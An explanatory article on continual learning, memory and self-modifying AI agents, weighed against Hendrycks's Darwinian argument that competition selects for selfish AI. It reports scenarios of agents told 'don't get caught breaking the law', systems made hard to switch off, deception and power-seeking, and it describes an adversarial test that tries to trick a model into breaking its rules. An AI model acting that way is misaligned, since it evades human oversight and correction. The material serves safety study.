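# Continual learning, persistent memory and the Darwinian argument about AI risk

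## Two kinds of change and the Darwinian argument about AI

Continual learning, in artificial intelligence, means that a system keeps learning from experience while people use it and retains what it learns, ideally without losing earlier abilities. Persistent memory is simpler, in that the system stores text or data in one session and reads it back in the next. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, originally had neither. A developer trained a model, fixed its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts and which determine how the model responds) and released it. The model then stayed the same until the developer trained a new one.

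Many AI products are now more than a model. Here, "agent" means the whole system: the model, its stored memory, its tools (such as a web browser) and the scaffold, which is the software that prompts the model, runs the tools and manages the memory. An agent can change while it runs, through its memory, weights or code. Two agents that start out identical can behave differently after a month with different users.

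According to the Darwinian argument about AI risk, AI systems vary, people copy some of them more than others, and competition will therefore favour systems that are good at spreading, including selfish and power-seeking ones. This argument is about change in a population. Whether it gains or loses force once each agent can also change by itself depends on the difference between these two kinds of change, which biologists distinguished long before anyone applied the distinction to software.

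### Stars and species

Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, distinguished two kinds of change in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983). In one kind, a collection changes because every member changes. In Lewontin's example, stars as a group age because each star enters the main sequence (the long stable phase the Sun is in now), swells into a red giant, shrinks to a white dwarf and burns out. Lewontin called theories of this kind of change transformational. He included Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which giraffes as a species got longer necks because each giraffe stretched for the treetops and passed its longer neck on to its offspring.

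In Darwin's theory, members of a population differ from one another, and the proportions of each type shift as some persist and others disappear. No individual has to change. Lewontin called this variational change. Differences between giraffes living at the same time become differences between earlier and later giraffes. This process stops when the variety runs out, whereas transformational change would continue even in a universe of identical stars, because each star would still age.

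Only the core of Lewontin's idea of "transformational" change applies to AI, namely that a population changes because its members do. In the theories he had in mind, change also unfolds from within, through stages in a fixed order, and the outside world can only start or block it. An agent that picks up habits from its users has no fixed stages, and much of what it learns comes from outside.

Lewontin wrote in 1983 that, as far as anyone knew, the evolution of living things was the only historical process with the variational form. This is awkward for anyone who wants to apply Darwin's theory beyond biology, though he had been more open to doing so in 1970.

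### Three conditions and ten agents

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation); the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness); and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves. The conditions don't require genes, and Lewontin said explicitly that cultural inheritance would suffice. They don't require scarcity either: two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under natural selection if one divides faster than the other.

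The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the heredity condition is too strict if it requires fitness itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Lewontin's later wording requires only that the trait be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

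A simple example illustrates both kinds of change. Suppose ten agents are supposed to run a check before finishing each task. Five skip it on 10% of tasks and the other five on 30%, so the average skip rate is 20%.

- Every agent gets sloppier by 10 percentage points. Five now skip the check on 20% of tasks and five on 40%, and the average is 30%. This is transformational change.
- No agent changes, but the operator swaps four of the careful agents for copies of the careless ones, because the careless ones finish sooner. One agent now skips the check on 10% of tasks and nine on 30%, and the average is 28%. This is variational change, and also natural selection, since a heritable difference decided which agents the operator copied.

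If the operator had picked the four names at random, the average could have risen just as far. That would still be variational change, but biologists would call it random drift rather than selection. Random drift is unrelated to behavioural drift, the gradual change in a single agent's conduct that worries some AI researchers.

An observer who saw only the averages could not tell which process had produced them. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, pulls the two apart:

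$$\Delta \bar{Z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, Z) + \mathrm{E}_w(\Delta Z)$$

Z is the trait (the rate of skipping) and w is relative fitness, the number of successors an agent leaves divided by the average number. An agent that stays in service counts as leaving one successor, itself. The covariance measures how strongly higher values of Z are associated with leaving more successors. The second term is the average difference in Z between an agent and its successors, weighted by how many it leaves. When all ten agents get sloppier, each leaves exactly one successor, so the covariance is zero and the second term accounts for the whole 10-point rise. When the operator swaps agents, four careful ones leave no successors and the five careless ones leave nine in total, so the covariance is 8 points and the second term is zero.

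The two terms can also cancel. Godfrey-Smith describes a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which a trait is heritable and associated with high fitness, yet the population doesn't change, because offspring tend to have a little less of the trait than their parents had. Similarly, if a software patch cut the rate of each of the ten agents by 8 points just after the swap, the average would return to 20%, even though selection was as strong as before. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds to his recipe for evolution the condition that the trait must be inherited without directional bias. This condition may matter a great deal for agents that learn, because anything that pushes all of them the same way between one round of copying and the next, such as a patch or a lesson they all learn from their users, is a directional bias.

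The equation's terms also don't always separate selection from inheritance cleanly. A longer version has a third term, which is positive when the members that leave the most copies also show the largest increase in the trait. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to assign that term to either selection or inheritance.

### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known Darwinian argument about AI comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. His 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes two main claims: that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. The argument has six steps.

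1. (Variation) There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. (Retention) Later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. (Differential fitness) Some agents will spread more than others.
4. (Competition) Rivalry between companies and between states will make the selection strong, and will leave people little room to prefer safer agents.
5. (Selfishness) Agents that spread at the expense of humans will outdo agents that hold back.
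6. (Harm) Selfish agents that are more capable than people could take the future out of human hands.

Variation is the least controversial step in the argument. Hendrycks argues that there will be many different AIs, rather than the single all-powerful AI that escapes from one laboratory in an older picture. Armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt agents to their own purposes. Groups of varied systems also tend to make better decisions than one system alone and are less likely to fail all at once.

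In the paper, Hendrycks says that retention requires only some similarity between one version and the next. Lecture slides by Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, list three routes: copying a model, modifying it (for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task), and imitation of one AI by another. Even a model trained from scratch counts, since developers reuse successful designs and datasets.

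"Some similarity" between generations does not establish heredity in Lewontin's sense, which requires offspring to be more like their own parents than like other members of the parents' generation. Suppose every company trained its next model on the same data and borrowed the same ideas from all its rivals. Each new model would resemble its own predecessor no more than it resembled the other old models. The differences among the old models, which selection works on, would be lost. Real developers do build on their own earlier models, so the condition probably holds to some degree.

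Hendrycks illustrates differential fitness with traits that could help an AI to spread. One is being useful, and another is merely seeming useful, which training can produce when it rewards answers people like. An AI that is built into daily operations and inconvenient to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. A shorter version for the magazine *TIME*, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), gives the example of social media recommendation algorithms. Platforms keep and fine-tune the ones that hook users, and discontinue the ones that don't. This example combines both kinds of change, because choosing which algorithms to keep is variational and fine-tuning them is transformational.

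Hendrycks's argument relies heavily on competition. In his scenario, companies hand over small tasks to AI agents first, then larger ones. After months without errors, they reduce supervision because it costs money. Some companies give their agents weaker constraints than others do, such as "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of "don't break the law". An agent with the weaker constraint has more options, so it sometimes does better, and companies that refuse to use such agents fall behind. Hendrycks also notes that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect, whereas AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules of the game alone, and its reasoning is much harder to follow. Large language models then showed abilities that their developers had neither planned nor foreseen.

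The history shows developers repeatedly giving up transparency for performance, but not that rivalry was the cause, because a developer with no competitors would also have preferred the method that worked. Selection doesn't require rivalry either, since Lewontin's bacteria evolve even when nothing is scarce. Rivalry does make selection stronger, and it gives a reason to think that the people in charge cannot simply choose otherwise.

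That last point answers the objection that humans pick which AI systems to keep, so the selection is artificial, like a breeder's. In an appendix, Hendrycks replies that a developer who selects an AI for its competitiveness is selecting what the market would select, so the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not productive. He cites Godfrey-Smith, who says the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. But Godfrey-Smith makes the remark while listing what a definition of natural selection may leave out. It supports the view that a process can involve human choice and still fall under Darwin's theory, but it doesn't address what humans will choose. For that, Hendrycks relies only on the competition step.

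Hendrycks uses "selfishness" as evolutionary biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at others' expense. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again. The behaviour requires no malice, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon be outcompeted. By the same standard, an AI that takes over somebody's job is often behaving selfishly, even without any intention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret.

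Such a broad definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, since spreadsheets also put clerks out of work. The frightening traits are deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power, and Hendrycks concedes in the appendix that selfishness in this sense does not entail self-preservation or the pursuit of power. An agent might spread best by giving power to its offspring or by sacrificing itself for its relatives. The case for expecting AIs to have the frightening traits rests on the particular advantages those traits bring, such as being hard to switch off.

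Evolution has also produced plenty of cooperation, but Hendrycks argues that the known mechanisms behind it would not protect people. Animals return favours when they can expect something back, but a far more capable AI would have little to gain from humans. Kinship favours relatives, and AI systems are more closely related to one another than to us. Selection between groups promotes loyalty within the group and hostility to outsiders. Moral reasoning would help only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. In *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are unconvinced that selection would make AI systems selfish. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts the danger only for AI systems that reproduce without human supervision.

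The last step, harm, rests on an analogy. Tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, and their survival now depends on what people decide.

### Which steps need variational change

| Step | Needs variational change? |
|---|---|
| Variation | Yes. Differences between agents are what selection sorts. |
| Retention | Yes. Differences must carry over into the copies. |
| Differential fitness | Yes, by definition. |
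| Competition | Not by itself. A company under pressure can replace its agent with a copy of a rival's, or push the agent it already has to change. |
| Selfishness | Yes, in Hendrycks's version. Selfish traits become common because their bearers leave more copies. |
| Harm | No. A selfish and very capable agent is dangerous however it came to be selfish. |

An agent could become selfish by learning, even if it had no rivals and was never copied. People would still have reason to worry, but evolution would not explain the selfishness, and the example of the lions would be irrelevant.

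Hendrycks does not separate the two kinds of change. His "paths to retention" include AI systems that alter their own strategies and keep the ones that work best, which is a change inside one agent. He warns that, after release, adaptive systems could go through thousands of unsupervised changes per hour. He concludes that evolutionary pressure will be high if AI systems adapt rapidly, since "multiple AI generations could be squeezed into a matter of minutes".

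If each self-edit counts as a generation, the agent before the edit is the parent and the agent after it is the offspring. Every parent then has exactly one offspring, so fitness is the same for all and the covariance in the Price equation is zero. Any change in the population is therefore transformational, however often agents edit themselves. Rapid self-modification can produce new variation for selection to act on, but it amounts to fast evolution by natural selection only if people also copy some of the modified agents more than others, or if an agent produces several candidate versions of itself and discards most of them.

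### What counts as the individual

All of this depends on what we count as an individual. In the example, the individuals were agents. If they had been models, the conclusion would have been different. When an agent writes a note to its memory and acts on it the following week, the agent has changed, but its model's weights have not. Whether "This AI has not changed since its release" is true can therefore depend on whether "AI" refers to the model or the agent.

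Suppose that the ten agents all run on one model and differ only in what their memories hold. If we treat models as the population, there is no variation for selection to act on. But five of the agents are careful and five are careless, so the operator's replacement of four of them counts as natural selection if we treat agents as the population. Now suppose instead that the developer puts a new model under all ten agents and leaves their memories in place. A new type of model has replaced an old one, but the same ten agents remain, all of them changed.

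Lewontin pointed out in 1970 that the three conditions can apply at any level, from molecules and genes up to species and ecosystems. One of his examples is the immune response. In the theory he describes, the body has many types of cell, each making its own antibody, and an infection makes the matching type multiply. The animal undergoes transformational change by acquiring an immunity during its lifetime, and this happens through variational change among its cells, as one type becomes more common than the others.

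Learning within an AI agent may or may not involve selection. An agent that tries five strategies and keeps the best is doing something like selection among strategies, but one that corrects a mistaken note in its memory is not. *Learning and Selection* (2008) concludes that, for learning in general, some processes are selection processes and many are not.

Selection at two levels can act in opposite directions. Lewontin reports that in one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, selection among the particles inside a cell favours the abnormal kind, while selection among whole moulds works against it, because a mould with only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, a shortcut stored as text could spread from one agent's memory to another's while customers abandon the agents that use it.

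The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as something that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that how well it does affects what is copied. Here the agent is the interactor, because users deal with it as a whole and keep or drop it as a whole. They or the developer may then copy the weights, a memory file or a page of instructions. Hendrycks's argument is also about agents and what they do in the world, so it makes sense to start with the agent as the unit, and a lasting memory update then counts as transformational change. For a developer deciding which weights to train further, the individual is the model, which the same update leaves unchanged.

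## How a running AI system can change

An agent can keep what it learns in two places: in the model's weights, or somewhere outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn on the job, covers both with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the lasting state outside them, such as notes, skill files and the scaffold's code. The experience e is what the agent can learn from at step n, usually a record of its conversations and tool calls plus any feedback. U is the update procedure, which takes the old weights, the old state and the new experience and returns new weights and a new state. U has a subscript because it can change too, for example when an agent rewrites the code that manages its memory.

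Suppose an agent sends a date to a booking tool in the wrong format and gets an error. It could write a note about the right format, which changes only s, or its developer could train the model on the corrected call, which changes only θ. If neither happens, the agent may still get the format right for the rest of the session (one conversation or one task), because the error message is still in the context window, the text that the model can process at once. The next session starts with an empty window, so the agent is likely to repeat the mistake.

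Three of the four mechanisms below produce transformational change in the agent if their changes last. The fourth, self-modification, mostly does not, at least in its best-known form.

### Persistent memory

In its simplest form, persistent memory is a set of files. The scaffold saves text that the model has written and later puts it back into the context window. The model gets better instructions, some of which it wrote in an earlier session, but it is not trained further.

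The agent first has to decide what to write down. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes deciding by fixed rules (save a summary after every session), by the model's own judgement as it works, and by policies that developers train on how well later tasks went. A note can record an episode ("Tuesday's deployment failed"), a fact ("this customer pays in euros") or a procedure ("start the database before running the tests"). The store can be a text file, a database, a graph of linked facts or a folder of code.

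A short file can go into the context window whole, but a large store doesn't fit, so the scaffold has to search it. One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces from each note, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scaffold converts the current request in the same way, finds the few notes whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the context window. A note that is never retrieved has no effect, even though it is still on the disk. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* calls this "functional forgetting". Bigger stores also return more notes that are irrelevant, out of date or in conflict with one another, and these can make the agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

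Merging keeps the memory store manageable. The model condenses ten notes into one, drops duplicates and resolves contradictions. This loses information, sometimes including important details. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues warn in *Always-On Agents* (2026) that a summary can do well on recall tests even if it omits the one identifier or date that a later action needs.

Merging also makes deletion harder. If an agent saves a home address in a note and later works it into a summary, deleting the note leaves the address in the summary. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that researchers paid more attention to collecting and retrieving state than to correcting or deleting it. Rollback, which returns the memory and everything derived from it to an earlier point, was the rarest capability.

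Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Developers use the file for things like naming conventions and the command that runs the tests, and the agent can edit it too. If the agent fails three times to run a test suite and then discovers that the database has to be running first, it can add a line saying so. The next session begins with an empty context window and the same weights, but the agent reads the line and starts the database. Skill files hold longer procedures. The agent normally sees only a short description of each skill and opens the full file when a task calls for it, so a large collection takes up little of the context window.

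These files last until somebody edits or deletes them, even if the developer swaps in a new model. Anyone can read them, and if they are in the same version-control system as the rest of the project, a reviewer can see who changed each line and when. But a reader can't tell from the file alone how much weight the model will give each line. The agent's behaviour depends on which lines the scaffold retrieves and what else is in the context window at the time. Ding and colleagues, for example, describe a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

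### Weight updates during use

A saved note helps an agent only when it is in the context window, whereas a lesson trained into the weights needs no retrieval and may carry over to situations the note didn't mention. To train such a lesson in, a developer has to turn ordinary use into training data, which requires a record of what the agent did and some signal of whether it did well.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a prototype that does this continuously. The name stands for "continual learning as a service". From outside, the system looks like any chat model. Behind the interface, one graphics processor answers requests while another trains, in a loop:

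1. The model handles a conversation, and the server saves every exchange.
2. A checking program marks each response as a pass or a fail and adds a sentence or two of feedback.
3. The marked examples go into a replay buffer, a store with room for 512 of them. When it is full, the oldest drop out.
4. Whenever the buffer holds at least 32 examples, the training processor draws 32 at random and adjusts the weights to make the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.
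5. The answering processor loads the new weights without shutting down.

A training step takes five to ten seconds and a conversation takes 30 to 60 seconds, so several updates can fit into one conversation. Companies that train on live use have updated their models less often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its Composer model as often as every five hours.

CLaaS doesn't train all of the model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large matrix of weights W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

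$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Training adjusts only A and B, and c is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting Fallah and colleagues chose, A and B together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The correction, known as an adapter, is a separate file, so an operator can remove it and get the released model back.

Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS by giving the model, Qwen3-8B, a list of rules to follow while a second model tried to trick it into breaking one. The attacker had three attempts per conversation and learned from its failures. Without updates, Qwen3-8B resisted the attacks in 27.2% of cases. After 100 training conversations with the best version of CLaaS, it resisted them in 75.2%.

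They also tried memory in place of training. This version kept the checker's feedback on earlier attacks in the prompt, up to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and dropped the oldest entries when space ran out. It finished at 24.1%, no better than with no learning at all. The comparison is a bit unfair to memory, since the notes were a running list with no selection or merging. The task also suits training, because the defender has to follow every rule at once while the attacker needs only one gap. Notes about old attacks help little with new combinations of rules.

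The replay buffer matters a great deal. Fallah and colleagues varied how long an example could stay in use, counted in weight updates since the model produced it. With a simple training method that learns only from pass or fail, the final success rate was 31.2% when examples expired after one update and 43.9% when they expired after 25. At 50, training collapsed. An old example shows what the model did with its old weights, and the further the weights have moved, the less it reveals about what the model would do now. The training formula corrects for this by multiplying each example by a ratio:

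$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{then}}(\text{response})}$$

The correction uses the probability that the current model would give the response, divided by the probability under the model that originally gave it. It works only while the two models are similar. The best method, self-distillation, still worked with examples up to 50 updates old. In self-distillation, a slowly changing copy of the model is given the checker's written feedback, and the working model is trained to imitate the copy's improved answers. This gives a training signal for every word instead of one pass-or-fail signal per response.

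The bigger obstacle to updating weights in use is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since 1989. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks. For example, a toy model with two weights might answer an input (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training on an old task, which requires the answer 2 to the input (1, 1), set both weights to 1. A new task requires the answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero. The model now answers the new input correctly but gives 4 instead of 2 for the old one.

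The toy model could have got both tasks right with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training did not find that solution because nothing in the new data penalised a wrong answer to the old input. Chen and colleagues sort the remedies into three families.

- Rehearsal mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the toy model this would find the solution that works for both. The developer has to store old data, though, which takes space and may raise privacy problems.
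- Regularisation adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to earlier tasks. It needs no stored examples.
- Architectural methods freeze the old weights and give each new task some weights of its own. They protect old abilities best, but the extra modules pile up and the tasks learn less from each other.

CLaaS borrows from two of these families. Its adapter leaves the original weights frozen, and its buffer rehearses only recent conversations, not the model's original training data. Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from the model's best success rate on an earlier batch of conversations to its final rate on that batch. The drop was 4.2 percentage points with self-distillation and 8.9 with the running list of notes. All the batches contained the same kind of attack, so these figures don't show whether the model also got worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. Freezing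 W doesn't rule that out, because the adapter changes the output of every layer it is attached to.

An update of this kind lasts until a later one overwrites it or the operator removes the adapter. Nobody can read the update, because it is spread over hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, and no line in the file holds the lesson from a particular conversation. The operator can inspect the training examples, test the model before and after the update, or discard the whole adapter, but removing a single lesson is much harder than deleting a note.

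The rules in this test were precise enough for a short program to check whether a response broke one. No such program exists for most of what people ask of an AI system, so a company has to rely on weaker signals, such as whether the user accepted a suggestion.

### Test-time training

Test-time training also changes weights, but much faster and usually without feedback. The system makes up an exercise from the input it is processing and trains on that. The idea took hold in image recognition in 2020, when Yu Sun and colleagues had a model practise on each new image before classifying it, for instance by working out which way up the image was.

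In language models, the weights that change are usually a small network inside a larger one. Researchers call them fast weights, here written W, to distinguish them from the slow weights that stay fixed after ordinary training. As each token arrives, the slow weights compute two lists of numbers from it, a key k and a value v. The exercise is to produce the value when given the key, and the loss ℓ measures how far off the small network is:

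$$\ell(W; k_t, v_t) = \lVert f_W(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The fast weights then take one step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; k_t, v_t)$$

The step size is η, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To look something up later, the model computes a query instead of a key, feeds it to the small network, and uses the output.

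The memory changes more when an input differs more from what the memory predicts. Suppose the small network has a single weight W, which starts at 0, and the key is 1, the value is 2 and the step size is ¼. The network outputs 0 instead of 2, so the gradient is −4 and W moves to 1. If the same pair comes again, the error is half as large, so the gradient is −2 and W moves to 1.5.

Titans, a design by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, adds two things to this rule:

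$$S_t = \beta_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; k_t, v_t), \qquad W_t = (1 - \alpha_t) W_{t-1} + S_t$$

S is a running total of recent surprises, so a surprising token raises the importance of the tokens just after it, which may be unremarkable but belong to the same event. The factor 1 − α makes old content fade. The model computes α from each input, so it can clear the memory quickly when the subject changes. Titans combines this memory with attention, the standard mechanism by which a language model uses the text in its context window. Attention handles the recent text exactly, and the fast weights hold a compressed version of what came before.

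Nested learning, which Behrouz and colleagues proposed in 2025, generalises the idea by describing a model as a set of learning processes, one inside another, each updating at its own rate. In an ordinary language model, attention responds to every token and the slow weights never change after training. Nested learning adds blocks of weights that update at intervals between these two extremes, such as every few tokens for one block and every few thousand for another. Fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while slow blocks keep what has proved useful for longer. Under the proposal, a model can also learn its own update rule, so in the formula at the start of this section, experience changes U as well as θ and s.

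These changes outlast the session only if the operator saves them, which the standard setup does not do. The fast weights start from the same initial values for each new input, and the server discards them afterwards, so they are closer to the context window than to a file of notes. The slower blocks in nested learning are natural candidates for saving, but they too persist only if someone saves them. An operator who stored the fast weights and loaded them for the user's next session would have a form of continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* likewise counts test-time training as a contribution to continual learning only when the adaptation carries over to later interactions.

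*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* classes Titans as adaptive parametric memory, alongside methods that edit a model's weights, and points out that its effects last after the original text has left the prompt. This is correct, and it helps a model reading a very long document, since page 3 can still influence the answer on page 900. But such descriptions can easily give the impression that the effects also outlast the session. If the server discards the fast weights overnight, the agent is the same the next morning as it was the morning before, and no change remains for anyone to copy.

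People can't read fast weights any better than they can read an adapter. Fast weights are also usually gone by the time anyone looks, so an investigator would have to run the same input through the model again to recover them.

### Self-modifying agents

The fourth mechanism changes the scaffold's code but not the weights. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version called the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for realistic AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

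The system starts with one simple coding agent, consisting of a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main run), a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing whole files. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only this one. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model usually reads the log of one task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement. The parent then applies the proposal to its own code to create a new agent. The system tests this child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The parent stays in the archive unchanged.

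A parent's chance of being picked depends on s, the share of test tasks it solved, and c, the number of working children it already has. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma(10(s - 0.5))}{1 + c}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them gets 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be picked. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight is down to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being picked.

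Over 80 rounds, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The winning agents could view and replace individual lines, whereas the first agent handled whole files. They also made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose the best. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some of this gap is expected, because the search kept the top scorer on a small and noisy test. The improvements also carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

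*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) found no sign in the public logs that a self-improving agent's edits target the failures that prompt them. The system chose each failed task at random, so if the edits responded to the failure, they should have fixed that task more often than the parent agent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the task that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

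He then simulated the search with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help and had no effect on average. In the median simulated run, selection alone raised the best score to 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The simulation used figures from the same logs, so it shows that selection could have produced the gain but doesn't rule out other contributions. The test could also have missed a small effect of feedback. In He's separate experiment with a small model, Qwen3-4B, showing the model its own failure raised the chance of fixing it by 20 percentage points. Feedback can therefore direct an edit, but there is no sign that it did so in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

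All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here and can be measured from the logs. The agents vary. In the main run, the change in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, most of it real and the rest measurement noise. The agents also differ in fitness, by the formula above, and they resemble their parents. A parent that scored 10 points higher than another had children that scored about 6.5 points higher. The change is therefore variational, and it is natural selection, with agents reproducing according to their benchmark scores. No agent in the archive changes, though if the whole archive is treated as a single system, that system could be said to have changed itself.

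Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which each working child replaced its parent. The change is then transformational, apart from the weeding out of children that don't work. This version started at 20% on SWE-bench and never got above 23.3% in 80 rounds. It is a single run, but it suggests that one agent repeatedly editing itself, with the abilities that models had in 2024, made little progress. Self-editing did produce more working children for selection to act on. When agents edited their own code, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working child, against 33% when the original agent did all the editing.

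Most of the successors keep the archive and change how the search uses it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a parent by the performance of all its descendants as well as its own, since a mediocre agent can have good descendants. Group-Evolving Agents combines material from different branches. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves both the agents and the reviewer that helps judge them.

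*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) changes what the editing agent sees. Besides examining a single failure, the agent can compare the parent's attempts at several tasks, or compare the parent's attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch. In the second case, it works out what the other agent did better and writes its own version instead of copying the code. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this method raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley method reached 77.9% from the same start with the same number of tests and edits, and the Mendel method without the comparison between branches reached only 74.6%. The Huxley agent's gains also didn't carry over to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark not used in the search. It scored 13.3% there, slightly below the starting agent's 16.7%, while the Mendel agent scored 26.7%.

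In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns failures into proposals, and the agents couldn't alter it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code an agent can edit. The agents added persistent memory and performance tracking to their improvement procedures, and these additions still helped when the researchers moved them to a different kind of task. The researchers kept the archive and, in the main experiments, the fixed rule for choosing parents.

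*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, ELITE, which searches for improvements without using test scores. In each generation, the current agent proposes several improvements and builds each one on a separate copy of itself. A model then reads the code, identifies which changes are compatible, overlap or conflict, and writes a compatible set into one descendant. The descendant replaces the current agent only if it passes automatic checks that it runs. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE improved from 60.0% to 85.6%. Under the same conditions, the Darwin method reached 86.7% and the Huxley method 88.3%, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long, respectively.

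ELITE still produces variants and discards material, but it selects among pieces of code inside one line of descent, so the change from one agent to the next is transformational. Although the run without an archive stalled, ELITE shows that self-modification can make progress without a population of competing agents, provided that something can judge the edits, in this case a model reading code.

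| System | What decides which changes continue | Benchmark | First agent | Best or final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | An agent's own score and number of children | SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (in Liu and colleagues) | The scores of an agent's descendants | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu and colleagues) | The same, with edits that compare tasks and branches | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
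| ELITE (Ren and colleagues) | A model's reading of the code | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% |

The gains within a row are more informative than the differences between rows, because the searches used different models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for the Huxley method with another model on the same 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Liu and colleagues' first agent scored higher than that before any search began.

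All of these searches happen before an agent is deployed, but an agent can also rewrite its scaffold during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which starts with a basic scaffold and builds itself new tools while it works on a software problem. This is transformational change in a running agent for as long as the agent keeps the tools.

New code lasts until somebody replaces it, and programmers can read it and compare it line by line with the previous version. They can also use the archive to trace where each change came from. The code gets harder to read as edits accumulate, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make it too complicated for people to follow.

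### The four mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | What changes | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Notes, instruction files and skill files outside the model | Until someone edits or deletes them; copies can survive in summaries | Yes, though not how the model will use them |
| Weight updates during use | The model's weights, or an adapter added to them | Until later training overwrites them or the operator removes the adapter | No; people can inspect the training data and test the result |
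| Test-time training | Fast weights inside the model | Normally until the end of the session, unless the operator saves them | No |
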